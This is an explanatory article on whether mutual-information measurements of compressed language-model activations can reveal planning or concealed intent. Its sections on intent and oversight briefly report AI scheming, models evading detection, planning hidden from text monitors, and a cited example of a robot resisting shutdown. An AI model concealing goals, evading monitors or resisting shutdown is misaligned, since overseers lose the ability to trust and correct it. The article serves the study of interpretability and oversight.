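# Can Information-Theoretic Probes of Activations Reveal Hidden Planning or Intent?

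## What do these measurements claim to show?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Before each piece, it computes many numbers that users don't see, and interpretability researchers study these numbers to work out how the network produces its output. Some of them use information theory, the branch of probability that measures uncertainty in bits. They record the numbers, compress them into a small set of labels, and estimate how much information the labels at one point share with later labels or words. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to study how far ahead a model prepares its text. People who oversee AI systems want to know whether a model has a purpose that its text does not reveal. Measurements in bits provide much better evidence about the first question than the second.

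### How a language model produces text

A model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Researchers call this *autoregressive* generation. The procedure is the same for every kind of text, and it includes no designated place for an outline.

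Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that passes text through a stack of processing stages, or *layers*. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. As Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) explain in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, every layer then adds two updates to the vector at each position. One comes from attention, which brings in material from earlier positions in the text, and the other from a feed-forward network, which works on that position alone:

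$$h_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_t^{\ell} + \text{feed-forward}_t^{\ell}$$

The vector $h_t^{\ell}$ at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ is called an *activation*, or hidden state. The model converts the last layer's vector into one score per vocabulary entry, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) examines a coding model with 64 layers, which produces 64 successive activations for every token.

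An activation helps to produce the next token, and it can also affect later ones. Later positions attend to earlier ones, so a vector that the model computes at the end of one line of verse can affect a word eight tokens later. But each such read takes a layer, so Sen Sharma and colleagues point out that a state cannot pass from token to token more times than there are layers left. If a model sustains anything like a purpose over a long passage, it probably has to keep rebuilding it from the text, as they propose.

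### Uncertainty and shared information

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a variable is. If $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

and the unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, uses a playing card as the example. The four suits are equally likely, so the suit has an entropy of 2 bits. Someone who learns that the card is red still has two suits to choose between, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The average uncertainty left in $X$ after learning $Y$ is the *conditional entropy*, $H(X\mid Y)$.

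*Mutual information* is the difference between the two, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Suit and colour share 1 bit, while suit and face value share none, since a seven is equally likely to belong to any suit. The right-hand form compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if the variables were independent. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) lists the properties that make the quantity attractive: it detects nonlinear as well as linear dependence, it does not change when the variables are expressed in other units or coordinates, and it is zero only when they are independent. It is also symmetric, meaning that $I(X;Y)$ equals $I(Y;X)$, so it cannot show whether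 either variable influenced the other, or which one did.

In a hypothetical example, a model completes 100 rhyming couplets. Before each second line begins, a researcher records whether the model's compressed activation is labeled A or B. Afterwards, the researcher records whether the line ended in "night" or "light".

| | "night" | "light" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Label B | 10 | 40 | 50 |
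| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Without the label, the two words are equally likely and the entropy is 1 bit. Given label A the split is 80 to 20, and the entropy falls to $0.8\log_2(1/0.8) + 0.2\log_2(1/0.2)$, or 0.722 bits. Label B gives the same figure with the words reversed. The mutual information is therefore $1 - 0.722 = 0.278$ bits. If all four cells held 25 it would be zero, and if the two cells of 10 were empty it would be 1 bit, which is the ceiling here because the word has only 1 bit of uncertainty to lose. (All this treats the 100 counts as if they were the true probabilities, which is a considerable liberty to take with real data.)

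*Conditional mutual information*, $I(X;Y\mid Z)$, is the average information that $X$ and $Y$ share once $Z$ is known. Suppose that every couplet under label A opened with a line about ghosts, and every couplet under label B with a line about sunrise. Within each group the label never varies, so it cannot help predict the last word. Conditional on the subject of the first line, label and word therefore share 0 bits, although their unconditional mutual information is still 0.278 bits. Conditioning can also increase mutual information. Suppose we toss two fair coins and record whether they match. The record alone gives no information about the first coin, but combined with the second coin it determines the first. The mutual information between the record and the first coin is therefore 0 bits unconditionally and 1 bit conditional on the second coin.

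The *chain rule* splits the information that one variable carries about a pair:

$$I(X;(Y,Z)) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y\mid Z)$$

Let $X$ be an activation, $Z$ the next token and $Y$ the token after that. The information $X$ carries about $Z$ and $Y$ together is its information about $Z$, plus the information it adds about $Y$ when $Z$ is already known. The second term is the one relevant to lookahead, because an activation that only made "New" likely as the next word would also share information with a later "York", since the two words often occur together.

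By the *data-processing inequality*, processing a variable cannot increase its information about another. If $Z = g(Y)$ for some function $g$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$. Chodrow derives this by applying the chain rule to $I(X;(Y,Z))$ in both orders. Taking $Y$ first gives $I(X;Y) + I(X;Z\mid Y)$, where the second term is zero because $Z$ adds no information once $Y$ is known. Taking $Z$ first gives $I(X;Z) + I(X;Y\mid Z)$, where the second term cannot be negative. The two totals are equal, so $I(X;Z)$ cannot exceed $I(X;Y)$. Compressing activations into labels is this kind of processing, so the true mutual information between two labels is at most the true mutual information between the activations behind them. A low value may only mean that the compression discarded the relevant information. The inequality does not cover estimates from a finite sample, which can err in either direction.

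### Plans and intents

A *plan* is an internal representation of a later output or outcome that shapes the steps before it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning in language models: a representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word, and it must also cause the model to produce a context into which the word fits. Their simplest example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The largest model they analysed internally, Qwen-3 14B, has features that represent *accountant* before it writes the article, and those features push it towards "an" over "a". In a sentence about the capital of Texas, a model may represent *Austin* as soon as it has read "Texas", but it would write the intervening "is" regardless, so the second condition is not met. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language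 Models* (2025) uses a similar pair of conditions, requiring that the model encode a future token and that this encoding influence whether the token appears.

A plan in this sense can be as small as choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming, which takes one word of foresight and wouldn't normally be called a motive. An *intent* is a goal that leads to different actions in different situations, all serving the same end. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, similarly distinguish goals from habits, since a goal combines with new knowledge about the world and a habit need not. Experimenters test for this in rats by moving the water in a maze. A rat that stops going to the old spot after minimal training shows evidence of a goal, while one that keeps going there looks habitual.

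Sen Sharma and colleagues, who use "goal" and "intent" interchangeably, look for commitment before the action starts, the ability to reach the same end by different means, and persistence during the action. When they moved the internal encoding of a coding step from a Python program into a C++ one, the model carried out the same operation in different code. This goes well beyond the "an accountant" example. But each goal was a step of a few lines that the prompt had asked for, which is very different from the model having a purpose of its own.

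*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) instead defines intent in terms of reasons. An agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to bring the outcome about. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the money had been coming anyway, he would have left the garage alone, so he intended to get it. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. This example is awkward for any purely statistical reading of a mind or a network. Because Bob foresaw both outcomes, a record of his brain states might share as much information with the destruction of the car as with the insurance payment.

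None of these definitions is settled. Ward and colleagues state that no universally accepted definition of intention exists, and Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, find no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. The definitions don't require any assumption about consciousness, because they all concern the role a state plays in producing behaviour.

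A *hidden intent* is one that the model does not disclose in its output, in any reasoning it writes out, or when asked directly. This is broader than *scheming*, which the annotation guide in *SchemeArena* (2026) applies only to agents that pursue a long-term goal of self-protection or power and deliberately hide that they are doing so. An undisclosed goal need not have a sinister origin. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that, under their definition, intentionally resists being switched off because it could not fetch coffee without power.

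### Four claims of rising strength

When someone reports that a model's activations "reveal planning", the report could amount to any of these:

1. Two internal variables are dependent, so that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.
2. Activations carry information about output that the model has yet to produce.
3. The model uses that information, so that altering it alters what the model goes on to write.
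4. The model pursues a goal that it conceals.

A mutual information (MI) estimate measures the dependence between two variables. It can also measure information about future output if one of the variables is the future text. If both variables are labels for activations, as in the planning-horizon measurements of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, that interpretation requires an argument that the later activations are a fair proxy for the later text. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also write, "We do not interpret MI as a direct measure of planning".

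The estimate doesn't show whether the model uses the information, which is a causal question. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguish two terms. A "planning-compatible representation" is a place in the network from which a trained reader can recover the coming rhyme especially well. A "causally active planning site" is a place where swapping in the activation from a different poem redirects the rhyme. The end of a line might hold information about the rhyme only because attention copied it there, without any later computation using it. Hanna and Ameisen give a simpler example, a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. Future tokens are easy to predict from its activations, but counting in twos takes no planning. If the model always wrote the same sequence, mutual information would be zero because there would be no uncertainty to reduce. But if the starting number varies from run to run,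 mutual information rises as high as that number's entropy allows, even though the model still isn't planning.

The claim that a model has a concealed goal requires still more evidence. Researchers would have to show that one goal organises the model's behaviour across situations, and that the model keeps this goal out of what it discloses. To estimate how much information activations share with a goal, they also need a recorded value of the goal for each run, which they do not have when the goal is concealed.

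The claim about hidden intent is nevertheless the one that overseers want, whether they are a developer's safety team, outside evaluators or regulators. Evidence that a model plans its rhymes gives them no reason to withhold it from release, since some planning is part of being useful, but evidence of a concealed goal might. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) describes the ability and inclination to evade detection while pursuing harmful objectives as one way an AI system could end up outside anyone's control. Behavioural tests are weakest at detecting such a system, because it may behave well throughout the test. Hanna and Ameisen add that planning that never appears in the written text could let a model scheme without alerting the monitors that read it. Overseers therefore have reason to examine the model's internals.

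The action an overseer fears may also be rare, and because mutual information is an average over runs, it is small for rare actions even when the activation predicts them perfectly. If a model performs a harmful action once in a thousand runs, the action's entropy is about 0.011 bits. An activation that signalled the action every time, with no false alarms, would share only 0.011 bits with it, roughly a twenty-fifth of what the loose tendency towards "night" or "light" produced in the table.

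## How is planning estimated from compressed activations?

The couplet example had two labels and two possible words. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues build the same kind of table from a working network, with 256 possible labels for what the model computes while reading a prompt and 64 for what it computes at a later token. They measure how quickly the information shared between the two sets of labels falls as the later token gets further away. They use this to estimate the *planning horizon*, which is how many tokens ahead the model's current computation prepares its output.

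*Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, by Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (September 2025), describes the method and three experiments. A later version, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, keeps all three experiments and adds a larger model and further checks, some on artificial data with a known answer.

### Turning activations into codes

The researchers begin by choosing which activations to compare. In the horizon experiment, one set holds nearly everything the model computes over the *prefix*, the text it has in front of it before it starts writing:

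$$H = \{\,h_t^{\ell} : t = 1,\dots,T;\ \ell = 1,\dots,L-1\,\}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the prefix and $L$ is the number of layers, so $H$ leaves out only the last layer. The other set is a single vector, $h_{T+\tau}^{L}$, the last layer's activation $\tau$ tokens after the end of the prefix. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call it the *decision state* because the model computes the probabilities of the following token from this vector alone, and they argue that a later activation can therefore stand in for later text. The vector determines each token's probability but not which token is sampled. At $\tau = 0$, the decision state is at the last token of the prefix and determines the probabilities for the first token the model writes.

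These sets of activations are too large to tabulate directly. In the artificial grammar experiment, $H$ contains 135,168 numbers on average (16 positions × 11 layers × 768 numbers per activation). Two prompts almost never produce the same 135,168 numbers, so a table of raw activations would have one row per prompt, each with a count of 1. The researchers therefore use a *vector-quantised variational autoencoder* (VQ-VAE) to reduce each set to one label.

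A VQ-VAE starts with an *encoder*, a neural network that turns the set of activations into a shorter vector $r$. It then compares $r$ with a *codebook*, a list of $K$ learned vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$, and selects the nearest:

$$k^{*} = \arg\min_{k}\ \lVert r - e_k \rVert^2$$

The later calculation uses only the number $k^{*}$, called the *code*. During training, a second network, the *decoder*, learns to reconstruct the original activations from $e_{k^{*}}$. Prompts with the same code share a codebook entry, so the VQ-VAE reconstructs activations most accurately when it groups prompts with similar activations. The prefix codebook has 256 entries, and the decision-state codebook has 64.

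The training objective adds up four penalties, with weights $\lambda$ that the researchers choose:

$$\text{total} = R + \lambda_1 Q + \lambda_2 S + \lambda_3 U$$

- $R$ is the squared difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones.
- $Q$ is the distance between the encoder's vector and the entry it selected. Half of the term moves the entry towards the vector, and the other half moves the vector towards the entry.
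- $S$ grows when codebook entries point in similar directions, so minimising it spreads them out.
- $U$ uses a softer assignment, in which every entry gets a probability that shrinks with its distance from $r$. The term is the negative entropy of those probabilities, and minimising it works against *codebook collapse*, where nearly all inputs end up with the same few codes.

The last two terms are additions to the standard method. To discourage collapse, the training procedure also resets any entry that no input has selected for a while, and occasionally hides a random subset of entries so that the encoder has to use the others.

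This objective does not refer to the future. The VQ-VAE for the prefix and the VQ-VAE for the decision state train separately while the language model stays frozen, and neither receives the other's input. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues see this as the main advantage over a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from activations, because a probe may compute the answer itself instead of extracting it from the network. However, the compression keeps whatever helps to rebuild the activations. For example, a code that sorted prompts by length might reduce the reconstruction error considerably but share no information with the end of the sentence.

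### Turning codes into a score

After training both VQ-VAEs, the researchers run the language model on many prefixes and record a pair of codes for each run. They count the pairs in a table of 256 by 64, or 16,384 cells, and compute mutual information with a *plug-in estimator*, which uses the observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities. The estimator's error depends on how much data fills the table, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues judge the error very small at their sample sizes. Because the decision state has only 64 codes, the estimate cannot exceed $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits.

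They then divide by the largest value in the same experiment:

$$\text{nMI}(Z_A;Z_B) = \frac{I(Z_A;Z_B)}{I_{\max}}$$

$Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are the two codes, and nMI stands for normalised mutual information. In the horizon experiment, $I_{\max}$ is the largest value over all distances $\tau$, so the highest point on the curve is always 1. The curve therefore shows how shared information is distributed over the coming tokens, but not how much there is. For example, if one model's prefix code shares 2, 1 and 0.4 bits with three successive decision states, and another's shares 0.02, 0.01 and 0.004 bits, both models score 1, 0.5 and 0.2.

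Ustaomeroglu and colleagues deliberately rely on comparisons rather than the raw number of bits. They say the raw number means little because its ceiling depends on a codebook size they chose and because compression discards some of the original information. They add that their questions only need comparisons. The method therefore gives no absolute planning score, and a model with a slower decline does not necessarily plan more in total. They also state that the approach "can only capture aggregate phenomena", so an overseer with one suspicious transcript could not use it to find out whether the model had planned that answer.

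The measured horizon depends on the codes as well as the model. A transformer's last layer takes its input only from the layer below, so at $\tau = 0$ the full set $H$ completely determines the decision state. If the software always picks the most likely token, the prompt determines the whole continuation, and so does any record of activations detailed enough to identify the prompt. Uncompressed activations would then leave no uncertainty about the decision state at any distance, whether or not the model plans. A falling curve appears because the codes keep only part of the information in the activations, or because the software introduces randomness while the model writes.

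### The horizon in two artificial tasks

The horizon experiments use small transformers with the GPT-3 Small architecture. The researchers train the models themselves and compare two training objectives. *Next-token prediction* is the usual one. *Multi-token prediction* adds output heads during training so that the model also has to predict later tokens, up to four ahead in the grammar task and two in path-finding. This would presumably reward preparation. Both kinds of model still write one token at a time.

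The first task uses a context-free grammar, a set of rules for rewriting symbols, such as replacing "sentence" with "noun phrase, verb phrase". To generate a sentence, the researchers started with meaningless symbols and repeatedly replaced each one with two or three from the next level down, choosing at random among a few alternatives, until only final symbols remained. They generated four million sentences, each 16 to 67 tokens long. For the measurement, they cut a sentence off after 8 to 24 tokens and let the model write the rest.

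The prefix code shares the most information with the decision state at $\tau = 0$. By $\tau = 10$ the normalised value has dropped to about a fifth. Over the first ten tokens, the decline is only slightly slower in the multi-token model. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues again found a rapid decline when they repeated the measurement on a model with 24 layers and over 0.3 billion parameters. They interpret this as a short, local plan. But a decline would be expected from the grammar itself, because later symbols depend on random choices that come after the prefix.

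However, dividing every value by the one at $\tau = 0$ compares links between different tokens with a link inside a single token, which probably makes the decline look steeper than it would if the curve began at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 0$, $H$ includes the state one layer below the decision state at the same position. These two states may be very similar, because each layer only adds updates to the vector it receives. At $\tau = 1$, the decision state belongs to a new token, and the prefix can affect it only through attention or through the choice of that token.

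In the second task, path-finding, the prompt lists the connections of a small network of numbered nodes in random order, and the model must write a route from node 1 to node 2. If the connections are 1–8, 8–5, 5–2, 1–6, 6–4 and 4–2, then "1 8 5 2" and "1 6 4 2" are both correct. The actual networks also contain stray branches and *decoys*, which are paths that leave node 1 and look like the correct routes but end somewhere else. All node numbers except the start and goal are reassigned at random in every example, so the model cannot memorise that 8 leads to 5. Routes have two intermediate nodes in the short version and four in the long one.

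Here the normalised value stays high. On long paths, the prefix code keeps a comparatively large share of its information about all four intermediate nodes. On short paths, it shares more information with the decision about the second node than the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to a person working backwards from the goal, but note that the last step may simply be less uncertain once the connections are known. They conclude that the planning horizon depends on the task and that the training objective makes only a modest difference.

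Part of the contrast between the tasks comes from how the researchers drew the curves. The grammar curve runs from $\tau = 0$ to $\tau = 20$. The path-finding curves leave out $\tau = 0$, because the first token of the answer is always node 1, and they cover only two or four positions. So "stays high" describes a distance of at most three tokens, from the first intermediate node to the last, and no point on the path-finding curves has the built-in advantage that $\tau = 0$ has in the grammar. Each task also has its own VQ-VAEs, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues draw conclusions only from comparisons that keep the encoders and codebooks the same. The reversal on short paths is firmer evidence because it comes from a single setup, and dividing both values by the same number cannot change which is larger.

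### Information about the route not taken

A planner might consider several options before settling on one. To look for this, the researchers take the path-finding problems that the model solved correctly. Each has a second correct route that the model did not write, and at least one decoy. They measure how much information the prefix code shares with the unused correct route, and divide it by how much it shares with a decoy:

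$$\frac{I(Z_{\text{prefix}};Z_{\text{alternative}})}{I(Z_{\text{prefix}};Z_{\text{decoy}})}$$

The decoy is a sensible control. It appears in the prompt just as the alternative does, it starts from the same node, and it has no intermediate nodes in common with the correct routes. A model that had merely copied the connections into its activations, without working out which paths reach the goal, should give a ratio near 1. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report these results, with the spread across repeated runs:

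| Task | Training objective | Alternative-to-decoy ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths | Next-token | 7.60 ± 0.78 | 0.92 ± 0.03 |
| Short paths | Multi-token | 6.29 ± 0.17 | 0.88 ± 0.05 |
| Long paths | Next-token | 1.45 ± 0.01 | 0.60 ± 0.01 |
| Long paths | Multi-token | 1.82 ± 0.27 | 0.85 ± 0.02 |

All four ratios are above 1, so the prefix code carries more information about the unused route than about the decoy. The researchers call this branch awareness. It is good evidence that the model has processed the network's structure before writing anything, but a model could mark every node that connects to the goal without comparing routes.

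The sizes of the ratios are harder to interpret. A ratio of 7.6 could come from an alternative that shares 0.76 bits and a decoy that shares 0.10, or from 0.076 and 0.010 bits. Even on short paths, the prefix code cannot fully specify the alternative route. With 26 node numbers, there are 650 possible ordered pairs of intermediate nodes. Specifying one takes 9.3 bits, but a code with 256 values carries at most 8. The ratio measures some statistical tendency, which may be strong or weak.

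The researchers also changed the calculation between the two tasks, so the fall from 7.60 to 1.45 may not be due to longer paths alone. For short paths, another VQ-VAE compressed each whole route into one of 512 codes. Long paths have too many possible routes for this to be convenient, so the researchers instead measured the information shared with each intermediate node separately and took the average. This second method can miss information about combinations of nodes that the first would count. As an extreme example, knowing whether two coin tosses matched gives no information about either toss alone. Difficulty may still explain most of the drop, but the table doesn't show how much came from the change in method.

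Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that models which solve the task more reliably also keep more information about alternatives. The more accurate model has the higher ratio within each task, but this is based on only two comparisons. On short paths, the next-token model leads by 0.04 in accuracy, which is within the reported spread.

### Recent and older text

The third experiment estimates how much information the computation over earlier text shares with the model's current decision. The first version of the paper treated this as a third aspect of planning. The conference version lists only the horizon and the branches as planning properties and describes this analysis as a separate use of the same method. That seems right, since a model can draw on what it has read without planning ahead.

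This model has eight layers and was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. The researchers split the prefix into blocks of 16 tokens, compress each block at each layer into one of 1,024 codes, and measure how much information the compressed block shares with the decision state, which again has 64 codes. They then divide each measurement by the largest one across all blocks, layers and distances.

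At layer 7, just below the last layer, the most recent block scores 1.00 for the first token the model writes, and the block before it scores 0.57. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the model relies mostly on its most recent computations while retaining some information from earlier ones, although the evidence so far shows only statistical dependence, not causal reliance. The score of 1.00 has the same built-in advantage as $\tau = 0$ in the grammar task, because the latest block contains the decision state's immediate predecessor. Moving the decision state one token ahead lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.70, and moving it four more tokens lowers it only to 0.60.

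The paper's heat maps show the value dropping once and then staying roughly level over earlier blocks, although the paper describes it as decaying. At layer 7, the second block back scores 0.57 and the fourteenth, more than 200 tokens before the end of the prefix, scores 0.54. At layer 4, the older block scores slightly higher, at 0.40 compared with 0.38. These values barely change as the decision state moves ahead. If they measured the use of particular earlier words, one would expect distance to matter more. A topic that runs through the whole document would produce such a plateau, and so would sampling bias that adds a similar amount to every estimate.

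### A conditional measurement with the wrong subtraction

The latest block contains 16 positions, and the researchers wanted to know how much of its score comes from the very last one. Let $A$ stand for the codes of the earlier fifteen positions, $B$ for the code of the last position, and $C$ for the code of the decision state. The quantity they set out to report is $I(A;C\mid B)$, the information that the earlier positions add once the last is known. Rearranging the chain rule gives

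$$I(A;C\mid B) = I(A,B;C) - I(B;C)$$

The appendix prints a different identity. In the same notation, it reads

$$I(A;C\mid B) = I(A,B;C) - I(A;C)$$

which subtracts the wrong term. The right-hand side equals $I(B;C\mid A)$, the information that the *last* position adds once the earlier fifteen are known. This is the reverse of what the figure's caption describes.

The mistake changes the conclusion. The reported values, about 0.3 in most layers, measure what the last position adds to what the earlier fifteen already share, which is 0.7 at layer 7. Because these values are far below the latest block's own scores, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the earlier positions add little and that most of the dependence comes from the last. Measuring what the earlier positions add to the last would require $I(B;C)$, which the paper doesn't report. The published numbers would fit if the last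 position alone shared 0.95 and the others added 0.05, or if each contribution were 0.5. The original conclusion could easily be true, given how directly the last position feeds into the decision state, but this calculation does not support it.

A misprint in the appendix would be harmless if the calculation itself had used the correct formula. The heat maps indicate that it did not:

| Layer | Latest block's score at $\tau = 0$ | Latest block's score at $\tau = 1$ | Reported "conditional" value |
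|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

In every row, the last column is the first score minus the second. The researchers included the second score because they never made a code for the earlier fifteen positions. They argued that fifteen positions should share the same amount of information with the state that follows them wherever the window lies in the text, so they shifted everything one token along. They then added a sixteenth position, which let them reuse their existing block code. The conference version keeps the identity from the first version.

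Both shortcuts are approximations. Moving the window puts the decision state on a token the model wrote instead of one from a web page, so the two cases match only as well as the model imitates web text. To justify the added position, the appendix relies on a claim that the information shared between past and future text grows only logarithmically with length. *L2M* (2025), a paper on how much memory models need for long texts, finds that this shared information grows as a power law instead. The difference probably matters little here, because going from 15 positions to 16 raises a logarithm by 2.4 percent and a square root, one possible power law, by 3.3 percent.

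Correcting the subtraction would still leave a problem with the codes. The chain rule requires the joint term to use the same $A$ and $B$ as the other terms. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues treat the code for sixteen positions as the pair of codes for fifteen and for one, but it is a single label from its own codebook. That label may omit information that a separate code would keep. Suppose two positions each record a fair coin toss, and the decision state copies the first coin. A two-entry codebook for the pair can store only one coin, and if training settles on the second, the pair's code shares 0 bits with the decision. A separate code for the first position shares 1 bit. Subtracting gives $0 - 1 = -1$ bit, but conditional mutual information cannot be negative.

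A sound version would keep separate codes for the earlier fifteen positions and for the last one, and count how often each pair of codes occurs with each decision-state code. With 1,024 codes for the fifteen positions, 64 for the last position and 64 for the decision state, the table of counts would have more than four million cells to fill, compared with 65,536 for the block measurement.

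## How wrong can the estimate be with limited data?

Filling four million cells would take a great many runs, and even the smaller tables in the planning study have thousands of cells. With too few runs, the plug-in estimator gives a positive value even for unrelated codes. For the two codebooks in the horizon experiment, this error could be a hundredth of a bit, or it could be more than one bit, depending on the number of runs, which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not state.

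### Why unrelated codes seem to share information

If someone tosses a fair coin twice and treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, the estimated entropy is 0 bits when the tosses match and 1 bit when they differ. Each happens half the time, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits, although a fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. If they also toss a second, unrelated coin alongside the first, there is a one in four chance that both coins change between the first toss and the second. Each coin then seems to predict the other perfectly, and the estimated mutual information is 1 bit. Otherwise it is 0, so the average estimate is 0.25 bits, although the true mutual information is zero.

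More data shrinks the error without removing it. Let $p$ be the true probability of a label and $\hat p$ its frequency in $N$ independent runs. The plug-in entropy adds up $f(\hat p) = -\hat p\ln\hat p$ over all labels. The curve $f$ bends downwards, so random errors in $\hat p$ lower its average value. To a good approximation,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\hat p)] - f(p) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}f''(p)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(-\frac{1}{p}\right)\frac{p(1-p)}{N} = -\frac{1-p}{2N}$$

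The probabilities of the $K$ labels sum to 1, so the total shortfall is $(K-1)/2N$ nats. A nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

Mutual information is $H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$, where $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the pair. All three entropies come out too low, but the pair has $K_XK_Y$ possible values and therefore the largest shortfall, and the formula subtracts it:

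$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{-(K_X-1)-(K_Y-1)+(K_XK_Y-1)}{2N} = \frac{(K_X-1)(K_Y-1)}{2N}\ \text{nats} = \frac{(K_X-1)(K_Y-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

The result is old. Treves and Panzeri (1995), in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, worked it out for recordings from the brain, where data are scarce, and they credit an earlier calculation from 1955. For the 100 couplets with two labels and two words, it gives 0.007 bits, so the liberty taken there was harmless. The codebooks of the planning study are much larger:

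| Codes compared | Codebook sizes | Bias at 10,000 runs | At 100,000 | At 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix and decision state | 256 and 64 | 1.16 bits | 0.116 bits | 0.0116 bits |
| Block of web text and decision state | 1,024 and 64 | 4.65 bits | 0.465 bits | 0.0465 bits |
| Prefix and whole short route | 256 and 512 | 9.40 bits | 0.940 bits | 0.0940 bits |

The 9.40 figure cannot be right, because a code with 256 values can carry at most 8 bits. The approximation works only when there are enough runs for most cells to contain at least a few. For independent codes with equally common labels, the exact average estimate at 10,000 runs is about 1.23 bits in the first row, which is close to the formula's value, but about 2.8 bits in the second. The sound version of the conditional measurement, which has four million cells, would be too high by more than 2 bits even after a million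 runs.

All these figures are based on the assumption that every pair of codes can occur. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, show that only pairs with a non-zero probability contribute to the leading bias. If each of the 256 prefix codes can occur with just 8 of the 64 decision codes, the leading bias at 10,000 runs falls from 1.16 bits to 0.125 bits. In practice, we don't know which of the missing pairs are impossible and which just didn't occur in the sample. Counting every pair overstates the bias, and counting only the observed pairs understates it, so Panzeri and Treves use the number of observed pairs to estimate how many are possible.

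### A minus sign in the appendix

Appendix E of the planning study prints the bias formula with the opposite sign. It gives the bias as

$$-\frac{(K_X-1)(K_Y-1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

and then "corrects" the estimate by adding the same amount back. This contradicts the sources the appendix cites for the formula. Treves and Panzeri have the word "upward" in their title, and the 1996 paper subtracts the term.

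Readers can also check the sign without any sources, because mutual information computed from counts is never negative. When two codes are independent, their true mutual information is zero, so the average error must be zero or positive. A minus sign would be correct for entropy, which may be the source of the mistake. With 10,000 runs, following the printed method would increase a false estimate of 1.16 bits to 2.32 bits.

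A correction with the wrong sign probably did not affect the published results. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say that most of their figures use the uncorrected estimator. They also tried a method that the statistician Liam Paninski designed to keep the worst-case error small, and got essentially identical values. With small samples, a wrong sign would have made the values clearly disagree, so either the code had the right sign or the samples were so large that the correction hardly mattered.

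The appendix supports the second explanation. It describes the sample sizes as "very large" compared with $K_X$ and $K_Y$, and the resulting errors as very small. But the sample size should be compared with the product of $K_X$ and $K_Y$. Ten thousand samples is many more than 256 or 64, yet it still allows an error of more than a bit. The paper reports that the researchers had four million grammar sentences and 16 million training problems for each path-finding task. It seems most likely that they counted codes over all four million sentences, since they describe applying the codes to the full dataset. The bias in the horizon experiment would then be about 0.003 bits. But they state neither the number of pairs they counted nor any estimate in bits before normalisation, so a reader cannot compare the error with the quantity being measured.

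### What a shared error does to comparisons

Comparing estimates does not remove the problem, because the same upward bias in both values pulls their ratio towards 1. If the true values are 0.02 and 0.01 bits, their ratio is 2, but a bias of 0.1 bits in each reduces it to $0.12/0.11$, or about 1.09.

In the branch experiment, the biases for the alternative route and the decoy should be nearly equal, because both have the same codebook, the same number of runs and randomly assigned node numbers. An equal bias cannot lift the ratio above 1 if the true values are the same, and the measured 7.60 on short paths is, if anything, too low. Averaging over repeated trainings would not reveal the bias, because every repetition has the same upward shift, so the ± figures in the results do not include it.

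This bias is a bigger problem for the horizon curves. Adding a constant to every estimate makes a decline look gentler, so the bias can't explain the rapid fall in the grammar task, but it could explain a curve that stays high. With 100,000 runs, true values of 0.10 and 0.02 bits would give estimates of about 0.216 and 0.136, and a normalised score of 0.63 instead of the correct 0.20. The contrast between the grammar and path-finding tasks depends on a curve that stays high, so the missing sample size matters. A bias shared by both nodes can't change their order, so it can't explain the reversal on short paths, where the second node scores higher than the first.

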